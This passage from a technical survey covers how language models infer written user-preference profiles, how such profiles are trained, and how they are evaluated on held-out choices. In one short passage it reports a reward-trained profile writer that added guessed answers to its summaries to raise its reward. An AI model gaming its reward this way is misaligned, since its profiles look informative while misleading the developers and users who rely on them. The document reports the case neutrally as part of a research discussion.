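PROSE, which the same researchers published in May 2025, applies this approach to a person's own writing. It refines a description of the writer's style over several rounds and verifies it across multiple writing samples. The samples don't come with rejected versions, so the model can only compare them with its own drafts. This comparison should push the description towards whatever the writer does differently from the model. Habits they share, such as writing clearly or politely, will probably go unrecorded. That does little harm if the same model uses the profile, but it could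 matter if a different model does.

### Testing one principle at a time

Inverse Constitutional AI, which Arduin Findeis, Timo Kaufmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, produces a list of short principles instead of a prose description. Constitutional AI trains a model with feedback based on a written list of principles. The inverse method starts from people's choices and looks for a list that lets a language model reproduce them.

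A language model first reads the preference pairs and proposes principles that could explain each choice, such as "select the shorter email". Many of these principles are the same idea in different words, so the system converts them into vectors, groups those with similar meanings and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to every pair and records whether the principle favours the chosen item, favours the rejected one or doesn't apply. Finally, the system drops principles that rarely apply or often favour the rejected item, and ranks the rest.

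For the email user, the results might look like this.

| Principle | Favours the user's pick | Favours the other draft | Doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select the shorter email | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Select the less formal email | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Select the email that greets the recipient by first name | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Select the longer email when money is at stake | 1 | 0 | 4 |

This is the first procedure that shows the central uncertainty. Brevity and informality have identical records in the table, so the data don't favour either. A paragraph that says "prefers short emails that get to the point" hides this. The table also shows that the rule about money is based on a single choice, so a developer can have the system remove it by setting a minimum number of pairs per rule.

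The tie remains, though. If the final list contains both principles, they will conflict over the supplier's email, where the short draft is formal and the long one is chatty. If the list has room for only one, the system has to choose between them without evidence. Grouping can also remove a useful distinction. The system may keep only one of "short" and "gets to the point" because they are close in meaning, although an email's length doesn't determine whether it gets to the point.

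A larger problem for individual users is that the principles are tested on the same pairs that suggested them. A principle unrelated to the user's taste that favours one draft in every pair will match at least four of five choices 19% of the time. About seven or eight of 40 such principles would therefore do as well as "select the shorter email". With 20 choices and the same 80% threshold, the expected number falls to 0.24. A few dozen choices therefore make the individual tests much more convincing, provided the criteria don't overlap.

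Findeis and colleagues designed the method mainly to explain large collections of choices, for example to find out whether annotators favour long answers. But they also applied it to individual Chatbot Arena users, producing a separate list for each person. The procedure is the same, but most individuals provide little evidence.

### Training the writer model

The procedures so far use the writer model as it is, but a developer with data from many users can also train it to write useful profiles. Nobody has a collection of correct profiles for the model to imitate, so *RLPF* (2024) uses reinforcement learning. The writer model summarizes a user, and a second language model, which stays fixed, uses the summary to answer a multiple-choice question about that user. Correct answers earn a reward, and training makes the writer more likely to produce the kinds of summary that earned high rewards.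 A separate reward for length keeps the summaries concise.

Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, extend the idea in a system called PLUS, which trains the writer model and a reward model together. The reward model here is the Bradley–Terry model with a profile added. The writer reads a user's past conversations and produces a profile z. The reward model then scores two new responses, a and b, in light of z. If the user preferred a, the writer's reward is

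log P(a preferred to b | z) = log [1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a | z) − r(b | z))))]

where r(a | z) is the score of response a for a user with profile z, and log is the natural logarithm. Both models have the same objective, which is to make this quantity as large as possible on average over all the users and pairs in the data.

Suppose the email user picks a short draft. If the profile leads the reward model to give that draft an 80% chance, the writer's reward is −0.22. The reward is −0.69 if the profile is so vague that the chance stays at 50%, and −1.61 if the profile lowers it to 20%. The reward therefore measures how much probability the reward model gives the user's real choice when it has the profile. This is more sensitive than counting correct predictions. In the earlier calculation, two models with different priors gave the next short pick probabilities of 63% and 73%. Both predictions would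 count as correct, but their rewards would be −0.46 and −0.31.

Each round of training updates the writer first, then the reward model. The writer produces profiles for a batch of users, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called PPO updates the writer while limiting how far a single update can change it. The reward arrives only when the profile is complete, so another component estimates how much each word contributed. Then the writer stays fixed while the reward model learns to make better predictions from the new profiles. Nam and colleagues found in their experiments that training only one of the two models worked much less well, and they warn that the process can be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, since each model has to keep adjusting to the other.

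One of the datasets, which resembles the email problem, contains invented users who want to hear about either cats or dogs. After training, the writer model described one of them as interested in cat behaviour and not in dogs. Before training, it had written that the user "prefers short, factual information" and tends to reject detailed anecdotes. That pattern was a coincidence in the examples, as informality might be in the emails. A description based on it would not help the reward model choose between a fact about cats and a fact about dogs, so it would score about −0.69, and training steers the writer away from such descriptions.

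This is a stronger guard than checking a profile against one user's few choices, because the writer can learn from thousands of cases which kinds of explanation tend to hold up. Nam and colleagues also tried telling the writer that users typically care about helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions, without telling it which of these mattered to the user in question. Such a hint reduces the number of competing criteria, which makes sense when the developer knows what users disagree about. The hint was bound to be relevant here because earlier researchers had built these test users around qualities on that list.

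But the writer is trained on other people's choices. Suppose that many users make choices like the five email choices, that 90% of them care about brevity and 10% about informality, and that each follows their own criterion 80% of the time. When these users later choose between a short formal draft and a long chatty one, they will pick the short draft 74% of the time. A writer that always puts brevity in the profile, so that the reward model gives the short draft an 80% chance, will score −0.58 on average. One that describes the criterion as unclear, leaving the chance at 50%, will score −0.69, and one that always puts informality in the profile will score −1.25.

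Of these three, the definite statement about brevity earns the highest reward, even though it is wrong for one user in ten and none of that user's choices support it. Assuming that a user prefers brevity is a good prior for predicting choices across the population, but a user who likes a friendly tone will get a profile that confidently describes someone else's preferences.

When the two models are trained together, the summaries can also become a shorthand, since nothing in the objective prevents it. If the reward model learns that the word "concise" tends to appear with a certain group of users, the word can work as a label for that group, whatever it means in English. However, Nam and colleagues found that the trained summaries also improved the predictions of GPT-4 models, which were not part of the training, so shorthand is unlikely to account for everything the summaries convey.

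*POPI* (2025) replaces the reward model with a model that writes answers. One shared model condenses a user's signals into a short summary, and another uses the summary to generate a personalised response. Both train on the same preference objective, which favours summaries that make the generator more likely to produce the kind of answer the user chose. This approach is closer to what a writing assistant needs. But the probability a model assigns to a whole email depends on the email's length and fluency as well as the user's taste, so the signal is probably noisier than a judge's choice between two emails.

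*Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) presents AlignXplore+, a system that goes back to judging. The reward is the probability that a powerful separate model assigns to the user's actual choice after reading the summary. The training data come from splitting each user's history at many points, so the model has to predict every choice from the ones before it. For the email user, this would mean predicting the second pick from the first, then the third from the first two, and so on.

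Many of these predictions teach the writer little, since the choice is either obvious or close to random. The developers therefore compare how well a strong model and a weak model predict each choice:

learning potential = log (probability from the strong model ÷ probability from the weak model)

If the strong model gives the user's choice an 80% chance and the weak one gives it 50%, the score is 0.47, which suggests that the history contains information a stronger model could use. The score is zero when both models give the choice the same chance, whether that is 90% or 20%. If a user has unusual taste, both models may predict that user's choices equally badly, and the choices would then look like noise. The filter in SynthesizeMe has a similar weakness, because it discards the choices that its model failed to predict.

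A reward for prediction can also change what the writer puts in a profile. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a writer that summarises people for job recommendations. Before training, its summaries relied almost entirely on each person's own profile. After training, they covered more skills and more of the companies that people had shown interest in, as the developers wanted. But they also tended to get longer, and sometimes included a list of jobs the person might like. That list was a guess at the answer, and it steered the reward model towards the right decision. The developers then added penalties for length and format to address these problems.

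The equivalent in the email case would be a profile that ends "would probably choose a message beginning 'Hi Jonas'". If the guess is right, the profile gets a high reward without naming any criterion. A format penalty can remove an obvious list of guesses, but it is harder to write a rule against a hint that looks like a description. The user can't do much with such a hint either, since it contains no general claim about their taste to confirm or correct.

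## What does a fair test on unseen choices require?

A profile can fit every choice the writer model saw and still be wrong about the user, so researchers test it on held-out choices. The judge model sees each held-out pair without the user's pick, preferably with the two items in random order so that a bias toward the first item doesn't raise the judge's score.

Ryan and colleagues sort each user's conversations by time. The first half supplies the training choices, the next 20% the validation choices that SynthesizeMe uses to select explanations, and the last 30% the test choices. An email user with 20 choices would have 10 for training, 4 for validation and 6 for testing. Splitting by time makes sense because a profile in real use has to predict later choices from earlier ones.

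They also divide the users, with 40% for training, 10% for validation and 50% for testing. The optimiser that improved their profile-writing prompt used only the training and validation users. Choosing a prompt by its score on the test users would overstate its accuracy. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on 500 choices by the test users, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 55%. If luck affects each prompt independently, the best one will appear to reach about 59%. The effect is usually smaller in practice, because similar prompts succeed and fail on the same choices.

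Any model that learns from many people should be tested with all of a person's data on one side of each split, so that the person's preferences can't leak across. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) splits its data this way. A fair test of profiles needs the same split between users for everything the developer tunes. It also needs a split within each test user's choices, because the model that writes the profile has to see some of them.

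### Near-duplicates on both sides

Suppose the email user wrote to the landlord three times about the same deposit and picked the longer draft each time. If two of these choices are reference examples and the third is held out, the profile "wants long emails about the deposit" will predict the third correctly. That success is no evidence that the profile will predict the user's choice for the next email to a supplier. If near-copies of reference examples make up 40% of the held-out choices and the judge model gets 95% of them right, an accuracy of 55% on the rest becomes 71% overall. This overlap can also distort comparisons between methods, since a judge model given the raw examples can match a near-copy more easily than one given a short profile.

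Chatbot data contain many near-duplicate examples. In Community Alignment, a large collection of people's preferences between chatbot answers, users pick the best of four answers, so one choice can become three preference pairs with the same winner. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, warn that splitting the data by pair can put the same answers in both the training and test sets. A trained model can then memorise which answer wins, while an untrained baseline gains nothing from the overlap. For their own simulated users, the researchers held out whole prompts with all the answers to them.

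Holding out prompts still leaves related topics in both the examples and the test set. PRISM users had at most six conversations each, and Ryan and colleagues note that a user will probably have given several preferences on the same topic. Holding out whole conversations is safer, and holding out whole topics is safer still, though a user with five conversations has few topics to hold out.

Leaks can also come from other people's data. *SplitLight* (2026), a toolkit for checking recommendation datasets, looks for test choices made before training interactions with the same item, because the later interactions can reveal which items became popular. In Diginetica, an online shopping dataset, holding out one interaction per user left 89% of test targets with a leak. A prompt containing only one user's earlier choices avoids this problem, but a writer model trained on thousands of users does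 not.

### What ten choices say about one profile

Suppose the split is clean and the judge model predicts seven of a user's ten held-out choices. The 95% interval for the profile's true accuracy contains every value p that satisfies

|0.7 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 10)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed share and p for ten choices. The interval runs from about 40% to 89%, so seven out of ten is compatible with both an excellent profile and one that does worse than a coin flip.

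A developer can also ask how many choices it takes to tell a useful profile from guesswork. If the profile's true accuracy is p, the approximate number is

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference from 50%.

| True accuracy of the profile | Held-out choices needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 |
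| 60% | about 190 |
| 70% | about 47 |
| 80% | about 20 |

Almost no individual supplies this many. The median Chatbot Arena user's seven pairs leave only about two for the test.

Researchers get around this by pooling users. For the judge models that Ryan and colleagues prompted, the 95% intervals are about ±4 points on Chatbot Arena and about ±1.2 points on PRISM. Pooled choices carry less information than the same number of independent choices, because predictions for the same user tend to succeed or fail together. With six choices per user and a correlation of 0.1 between the outcomes of those predictions, 540 choices carry only as much information as 360 independent ones.

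Accuracy pooled across users shows whether a method works on average, but not whether a particular profile does. Suppose a method is right 60% of the time because half its profiles have a true accuracy of 70% and the other half have 50%, which is no better than guessing. If a user's profile predicts seven out of ten choices correctly, there is still a 31% chance that it is no better than guessing. A developer could therefore correctly report a significant gain across users without being able to tell any one of them whether their own profile works.

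### The user's own inconsistency

Even a perfect profile will mispredict some choices. If a user goes against their own preference 10% of the time, the best strategy is to always predict the item they prefer, which will be right 90% of the time on average. A predictor can beat that only by luck, which is common in small tests. In a test of ten choices, a perfect profile would predict all of this user's choices correctly 35% of the time.

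Researchers can estimate this ceiling by asking people to make the same choice twice. With a slip rate of e, a user picks the same item both times with probability

(1 − e)² + e²

where the second term covers two slips in a row. A 10% slip rate gives a repeat rate of 82%. The repeat rate is lower than the ceiling because either of the two choices can go wrong, so a judge model can agree with users more often than they agree with themselves.

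*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how people want chatbots to use remembered information about them, includes such a test. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. If slips were equally likely in every comparison, this would imply a slip rate of 20% and a ceiling of 80%. But participants could also have reached 68% by having firm views on 36% of the pairs and picking at random on the rest (36% plus half of 64%), in which case the ceiling would be only 68%.

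These figures are rough because the sample is small and the formula ignores "about the same" answers, which participants could also give. But they change how to interpret an accuracy of 65%, which is halfway from 50% to a ceiling of 80% but most of the way from 50% to a ceiling of 68%. The researchers tested models only on comparisons where a participant had called one response "much better", because the "slightly better" judgments were too inconsistent.

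An accuracy far above any plausible ceiling should make a developer look for a leak. *LoRe* (2025) introduced a method that scores answers with a small set of shared reward functions and gives each user their own weights. Eldagla and colleagues found that its released code stored the preferred answer as plain text and the rejected answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could pick the winner from the punctuation. After they fixed the format, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model the method started from. The split between training and test data could not have revealed the leak, because the same brackets appeared in both sets.

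### Good predictions without any personal taste

A judge model can also score well by learning facts that have little to do with the user's criteria, such as that a person gives nearly everything five stars or that a product pleases nearly everybody. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Preferences in Personalized Recommendation?*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 Amazon ratings of books, clothing, kitchenware and electronics, and found that the average rating for a user or an item predicted individual ratings about as well as existing methods based on language models. Low error in predicting ratings is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned what someone likes.

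Their benchmark, PerRecBench, is designed to remove both averages. It groups people who bought the same item at around the same time, and a model must rank them by how much they liked it. Knowing that the item is good doesn't help with this ranking. The correct order is by *relative rating*, which is a person's rating of the item minus their average rating. Each person must have rated more than 20 earlier purchases, and any two relative ratings in a group must differ by more than 0.6. The benchmark contains 200 groups of two people, 200 of three and 200 of four.

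Tan and colleagues score the rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 expected from guessing. Nineteen language models, all from 2024, had average scores between 0.02 and 0.18. For a group of two, a tau of 0.18 would mean getting the order right 59% of the time. Giving GPT-4o-mini a written profile as well as some past ratings raised its average from 0.11 to 0.15. One earlier prompting method had a moderate error on ratings but ranked people less accurately than random guessing would.

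Subtracting the average may not fully remove rating habits, though. Suppose two people give the same kettle five stars, but one averages 4.8 and the other 3.9. Their relative ratings are 0.2 and 1.1, so the second person counts as liking the kettle more in the benchmark. A model that predicts five stars for everybody would rank the two people correctly once their averages were subtracted, without any information about what either wants from a kettle. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that their selection rules may favour popular items.

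### Keeping only the pairs people could disagree about

Some preference pairs contain an answer that almost anyone would choose, the equivalent of a popular product. If one chatbot answers the question and the other produces nonsense, a judge model can predict the choice without a profile. To exclude such pairs, Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench by applying three filters to Chatbot Arena and PRISM.

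| Step | Chatbot Arena: pairs (users) | PRISM: pairs (users) |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
| Keep users with at least five pairs | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Keep requests where tastes could differ | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Keep pairs on which judge models disagree | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (723) |

For the second filter, GPT-4o-mini assessed whether reasonable people could disagree about which response was better. This filter removed requests such as sorting a list of numbers. The model's assessments matched the researchers' labels 83% of the time, so some unsuitable pairs probably remain. For the last filter, five language models judged each pair in both orders. If all five agreed, Ryan and colleagues dropped the pair, reasoning that the choice was either too obvious or a likely mistake by the user.

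This filter lowers scores by design. Suppose 60% of the pairs in a dataset are obvious, and a judge model gets 85% of them right but only 55% of the others. Its accuracy is 73% on the full dataset and 55% once the filter removes the obvious pairs. The Llama judges that Ryan and colleagues prompted scored between 51% and 62%, and these figures aren't comparable with results from an unfiltered dataset. The filter may also lower the highest accuracy a judge could reach, because pairs on which five models disagree are probably close calls for many users too.

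The last filter also treats a choice as a mistake if all five models reject the chosen answer, but a user with unusual taste will sometimes prefer such an answer. A profile could help most with these choices. PersonalRewardBench therefore tests personalisation on contested questions, but it may provide little evidence about people whose preferences differ from what most models predict.

### Real and simulated users

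Only data from real users can show whether a profile predicts real people's choices. But nobody knows a real user's true criteria, so a correct prediction can't show that the profile gives the right reason. Real data also have gaps. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) needed several people's opinions on the same answers, which PRISM doesn't provide because its users didn't share prompts. The paper used language models to add judgments, giving 50 simulated opinions per prompt, but these depend on the models' assumptions about what people would say.

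With simulated users, researchers choose the true criteria, so they can compare a profile with them directly. They can also collect as many choices as they need, and the users never make mistakes in applying their criteria. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) uses three such datasets. UF-P-2 has two users, one who always prefers the answer rated higher for helpfulness and one who always prefers the answer rated higher for honesty. UF-P-4 adds one user who cares about following instructions and one who cares about truthfulness. PersonalLLM gives each user a different weighted mix of ten reward models. Simulated users are less realistic than real people, however. In UF-P-2, a writer model only has to identify which of two users made the choices.

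Simulated tests also allow shortcuts. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li et al., 2026) created 100 synthetic users with 1,300 known preferences. In its multiple-choice questions, a model had to pick the one recommendation out of four that suited the user. If the user disliked something, all three wrong options contained it, so a model could spot the right one without knowing anything about the user. Scores were far above the 25% expected from guessing. When the model instead judged whether a single option was suitable, scores were typically lower and closer to the 50% expected from guessing.

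A compromise is to take criteria from real people and generate the answers. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, had Gemini 3 Flash write one answer that met a person's criteria for a question and one that avoided them. Human raters scored the answers on those criteria, giving at least 4.8 out of 5 to those meant to meet them and about 1.5 to the others. But judge models did well even without information about the person, and Gemini 3 Flash reached 76% accuracy in one subject area. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personal criteria and what people want in general. The raters also found the rejected answers somewhat less helpful, which could let a judge identify them without knowing the person's criteria. A profile tested on these pairs therefore has to beat that 76%, not just the 50% expected by chance. And since each person contributes only one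 question, the benchmark can't test whether a profile inferred from someone's choices predicts their later ones.

Simulated users are most useful for interpreting a failure, because their preferences are known in advance. Eldagla and colleagues fitted numerical preferences, not written profiles, to real users of PRISM and Community Alignment. In Community Alignment, adding a personal component to the shared preferences changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. With real users, it is unclear whether they had no personal preferences that would help or the method couldn't find them.

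To check the method, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 simulated users who all judged answers from the same pool. If each user had judged different answers, a model could have succeeded by recognising whom an answer was for. A single set of preferences for everybody predicted 52% of the held-out choices, while individual preferences predicted 91%. They then planted an artificial preference in PRISM's own data, with 15 pairs per user, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. So the method can find a strong, simple preference in that amount of data. They acknowledge that real preferences could be weaker, or take a form that their numerical representation of the answers doesn't capture.

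## Do profiles predict better than no profile, or than the examples themselves?

A profile can't contain more information about a user than the examples it was written from, because the writer model had no other data from that user. (In information theory, this is the data processing inequality.) A judge model that reasoned perfectly and already had the examples would therefore predict no better with a profile added. Real judge models don't reason perfectly, so a profile could still help by supplying conclusions they would otherwise have to draw from the examples. Experiments suggest that this happens with some models and tasks, but that the examples are usually more useful.

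### Real chatbot users

The most direct comparison comes from SynthesizeMe (June 2025), in which Ryan and colleagues gave judge models a user's profile, a selection of the user's past choices, both, or neither, and measured held-out accuracy on PersonalRewardBench. The table shows the results for two 2024 models of different sizes from Llama, Meta's family of open models.

| What the judge model had | Llama 70B, PRISM | Llama 70B, Chatbot Arena | Llama 8B, PRISM | Llama 8B, Chatbot Arena |
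|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 54.4% | 56.7% | 52.8% | 53.7% |
| Profile alone | 53.8% | 53.7% | 53.7% | 57.4% |
| Selected examples alone | 57.8% | 62.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| Both | 57.0% | 62.0% | 53.3% | 57.9% |

With the larger model, the profile alone did not improve accuracy. Accuracy fell by half a point on PRISM and by 3 points on Chatbot Arena, though both changes are within the 95% intervals of about ±1.2 and ±4 points. The selected examples raised accuracy by 3.4 points on PRISM, more than chance would easily explain, and by 5.3 points on Chatbot Arena. Adding the profile to the examples did not raise accuracy further on either dataset.

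The examples in this test aren't entirely raw, though, because each comes with the explanation that SynthesizeMe kept for it. The judge model therefore gets an inferred reason for each choice. A general description of the user with no choices attached didn't help the larger model.

For the 8B model, by contrast, profiles added 3.7 points on Chatbot Arena, more than the examples did. Ryan and colleagues also had it write profiles with the prompt they had optimised on the 70B model. With these profiles alone, it scored 55.0% on PRISM, level with the examples, and 59.2% on Chatbot Arena. With both profiles and examples, it scored 55.2% and 61.6%, its best results. So a profile can help a model that is less able to work out the user's criteria from examples. But smaller models don't always benefit more, as a 3B model gained at most about half a point from any version.

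The checking in SynthesizeMe also did little to improve the profile when it was used without the examples. On Chatbot Arena with the 70B model, the baseline modelled on ChatGPT's memory, without checks, reached 57.6%, compared with 53.7% for SynthesizeMe's profile. With the 8B model, the baseline reached 58.1%, compared with 57.4% for a profile written with the model's own prompt. These differences are within the margin of error, but they give no reason to prefer the more elaborate profile if the judge model won't also see the examples.

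That margin may be wider than the published intervals. On Chatbot Arena, the percentages for the prompted judges are consistent with 568 verdicts and those for the trained reward models with 284, so the judges probably evaluated each pair in both orders. Two verdicts on the same pair are not independent, so the real uncertainty is probably closer to ±6 points than ±4. But all the methods were tested on the same pairs, which makes the differences between them somewhat more reliable than the separate intervals suggest.

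### More examples and other models

On Chatbot Arena, the accuracy of the full system with Llama 70B rose by about 0.8 points for each additional example, from 2 to 15 examples. Five were enough to beat the judge model with no information about the user. But for each number of examples, Ryan and colleagues could include only users who had supplied at least that many, so part of the rise could reflect differences between heavy and light users. Few Chatbot Arena users also have as many as 15 examples.

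Ryan and colleagues also ran the full system, with both profile and examples, on seven other models from the Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Accuracy improved in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset. The average gain was just over 1 point, and the largest was 3.2 points. They repeated the tests five times for the three Qwen models and found a statistically significant gain in three of those six combinations. They ran the GPT and Gemini models only once.

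The two exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on Chatbot Arena. Flash's accuracy fell from 67.3% to 66.7%, and Pro's from 68.1% to 66.4%. Ryan and colleagues suggest that Google may have tuned these models on the public Chatbot Arena data. If so, their training would already have given them much of the information in the examples. The drops could also be due to chance, since the results come from a single run. Gemini 2.5 Pro with no information about the user was still 6 points more accurate than Llama 70B with a profile and examples, so switching to the stronger judge model would have helped more than personalising the weaker one.

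### A model of everybody's taste

An ordinary reward model, shared by all users, beat all the prompted Llama judges. Ryan and colleagues trained it on everything except the test users' held-out choices, roughly 43,500 entries from PRISM and 23,000 from Chatbot Arena. The version based on Llama 70B reached 63.5% on PRISM and 71.5% on Chatbot Arena. Even the 3B version reached 69.0% on Chatbot Arena, 7 points more than the 70B judge with a profile and examples.

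The main reason is probably that the model learns from training what people on these platforms tend to choose. Suppose most users of a chatbot site like answers with headings. A judge model that hasn't been trained on the site's data may undervalue headings, and five choices by one user are too few to correct it. A model trained on thousands of choices would learn the preference, which helps it predict what nearly every user will choose.

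The benchmark also puts prompted judges at a disadvantage, because its last filter selected pairs that are specifically hard for language models. Those pairs aren't necessarily hard for a model trained on human choices. The high score on Chatbot Arena therefore suggests that language models disagree about many of these pairs more than people do.

Three earlier methods for training personalised reward models scored between 54% and 61%, much worse than the shared model. This doesn't show that personalisation is harmful, because those methods need several choices from each user, whereas the shared model could learn from everybody, including the thousands of people who made only one or two choices.

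Ryan and colleagues then trained reward models that also read the profiles, sometimes with the selected examples. With the 70B base, the best of these reached 64.0% on PRISM and 72.2% on Chatbot Arena, 0.5 and 0.7 points above the shared model. At least one version with a profile beat the shared model in only three of the six combinations of model size and dataset, by at most 1.4 points, and every gain was within the confidence intervals.

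A profile may have little room to improve on the shared model. In the small repeat test described earlier, people's inconsistency implied a ceiling on accuracy between 68% and 80%. That test used a different task, but if the ceiling on Chatbot Arena were 80%, personalization could add at most 8.5 points to the shared model's 71.5%. A developer who has thousands of choices from similar users should therefore train a shared model first. A developer launching a new product usually has no such data, so a few examples from each user may be the best information available.

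### Writing in a user's style

A profile used to write text for someone needs details that a profile used to choose between two finished items may not need, such as how the person opens and closes a message. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a PROSE profile conveys enough of this detail. GPT-4o played nine users, four who wrote emails and five who summarised articles. Each user had a fixed set of preferences, such as writing like an old-time radio broadcast, and supplied five sample texts.

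Another model then wrote for these users. A language model scored how well each text matched the user's true preferences, from −2 (clear contradiction) to +2 (clear match). The figures below are averages over four writing models from 2024, with standard errors of 0.05 or less.

| What the writing model had | Score | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | −1.00 | 0% |
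| PROSE profile | 1.07 | 73% |
| The user's past texts | 1.37 | 84% |
| Both | 1.49 | 88% |
| The true preferences | 1.83 | 100% |

The profile worked far better than no profile, and the texts themselves worked better still. But with GPT-4o as the writing model, the two were about equal (1.35 for the profile and 1.32 for the texts). This could mean that stronger models write better profiles. However, GPT-4o also simulated the users, and its own style may have been easier for it to describe.

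The example texts had the biggest advantage over the profile when a preference concerned the form of the whole piece. For a user who wrote in the style of a tweet, PROSE tended to list separate habits, such as using emojis for emphasis and one or two hashtags, without identifying the tweet style behind them. The profile did better on preferences about tone, such as being sharply critical. These different strengths may explain why using both gave the highest score.

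Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also asked 16 people to compare the results for some of the simulated users. The participants preferred text written using both a profile and past texts over text written using past texts alone 69% of the time. This supports adding a profile to the examples, though the participants were judging for simulated users rather than for themselves.

The benchmark's design partly explains the profile's large advantage over no information. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues chose preferences that language models don't follow by default. A real user who likes clear, polite emails would get much of what they want without a profile, so a profile would help them less.

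The descriptions were also less accurate than the texts written from them. On a separate rating of how closely a description matched the true preferences, PROSE's descriptions averaged 1.49, compared with 3.87 for the true preferences. A profile can evidently bring the writing closer to what a user wants without describing the user well.

### When the true preferences are known

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, August 2025) directly measured how accurately models describe a user's preferences. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to simulate users whose preferences depend on the situation. For example, one simulated researcher wants classical methods in work for one colleague and computational methods in work for another. The study tested ten models on 756 cases. In each case, a model read eight earlier conversations, in which the user gradually revealed preferences through feedback, and had to state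 what the user would want in a new request.

They scored the answers on precision, the share of the inferred criteria that were correct, and recall, the share of the true criteria that the model found. Suppose the email user wants short messages, first-name greetings and a clear deadline. If a model infers short messages, first-name greetings, bullet points and no exclamation marks, two of its four criteria are correct, so its precision is 50%. It found two of the three true criteria, so its recall is 67%.

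The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did about as well as this, with 49% precision and 65% recall, so about half of what it wrote about the user was wrong or irrelevant to the request. GPT-4o reached 37% and 52%, and no model exceeded 50% precision or 65% recall.

Finding the relevant conversations was most of the difficulty. When Kim, Lee and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet only the conversations that shared the new request's context, its precision rose to 70% and its recall to 85%. They also read 50 of the worst answers from each of two other models. In 86% of its errors, DeepSeek-R1 had taken a preference from the wrong context, while Llama 3.1 405B more often repeated something obvious from the request (50%). Only 2% to 4% of these errors were preferences with no basis in the conversations.

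The models had much more trouble inferring the preference than writing a response to fit it. When given the true preference, nine of the ten wrote responses that scored between 8.7 and 9.7 out of 10, compared with 4.9 to 7.7 when they had to infer it. A correct profile would have greatly improved the responses for these users, but the models could not reliably produce one.

*CUPID* tests how well models can describe a preference. Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, ask whether models can use past choices directly, with no written profile. The version dated April 2026 tests GPT-5 and versions of Gemini and Claude. Their simulated customers split 100 units of money between two assets. Only one asset pays out, each with a 50% chance, and the prices change from round to round. Each customer chooses by maximising

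U = w × u(better outcome) + (1 − w) × u(worse outcome), where w = 1 / (2 + β)

Here u is the value of an amount of money. Its curvature depends on ρ, which measures aversion to risk, while β measures aversion to disappointment. At β = 0 the two outcomes get equal weight, and at β = 0.9 the better outcome gets 34% of the weight. The customers never make mistakes.

For a customer with typical attitudes to risk and disappointment, five past choices were enough for GPT-5 to recommend splits within 5% of the ideal on average. It did no better with 125 choices, but there was little error left to remove. More choices also didn't help it with most other types of customer. GPT-5 often learned a customer's attitude to risk, at least when that attitude was strong, but rarely their attitude to disappointment. For customers who disliked disappointment, its recommendations drifted towards an even split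 whatever the prices were. Gemini improved mostly for customers who strongly disliked disappointment, and Claude learned both attitudes across most of the range.

Kim, Kovach and colleagues also trained three standard statistical methods on the same choices, and all three improved steadily as the data grew. For most types of customer, the loss from following the best method's advice fell to less than 5% of what it had been with five choices. The examples therefore contained information that GPT-5 did not extract.

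So even if a profile adds no information, a separate step that works out the user's criteria could still help, because a model may fail to reach the right answer from raw examples that contain everything it needs. The study doesn't test whether writing a profile would help. Its customers also suit statistical methods unusually well, because two numbers describe each of them completely. There is no equally simple method for learning what somebody likes in an email.

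### Large gains and large losses

An average gain can hide large losses for some users, as *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, November 2025) shows. The study covered 307 people who had decided whether smartphone apps should have access to things like their location or contacts. Each person first spent about eight minutes writing a statement of their privacy preferences. A language model then made the same decisions, with and without the statement. The profile here is the user's own text, not inferred from examples.

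The statement raised GPT-4o's agreement with a user's decisions by an average of 4.0 points, and Mistral Medium 3's by 2.6. For individuals, the change ranged from a loss of 33 points to a gain of 55. Each person made about 48 usable decisions, so chance could move a person's result by several points but is very unlikely to move it by 33.

The test statistic reported for GPT-4o implies a standard deviation of about 12 points for the change. Groschupp and colleagues don't report whether the changes follow a bell curve, but if they do, a rough estimate is that more than a third of users would have been better off without their own statement. Very privacy-conscious people benefited most, probably because the model's default decisions suited them least. People whose statements were vague or didn't match their later decisions had less to gain.

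However, agreement with the user's first decision may not be the right target. When GPT-4o and a user disagreed about whether to allow access, Groschupp and colleagues showed the user the model's decision and reasons. The user then agreed with the model in 49% of 611 such cases. Some users had probably overlooked something, and others may have found the explanation persuasive. Some of the measured losses could therefore be cases in which the model followed the statement and the user did not.

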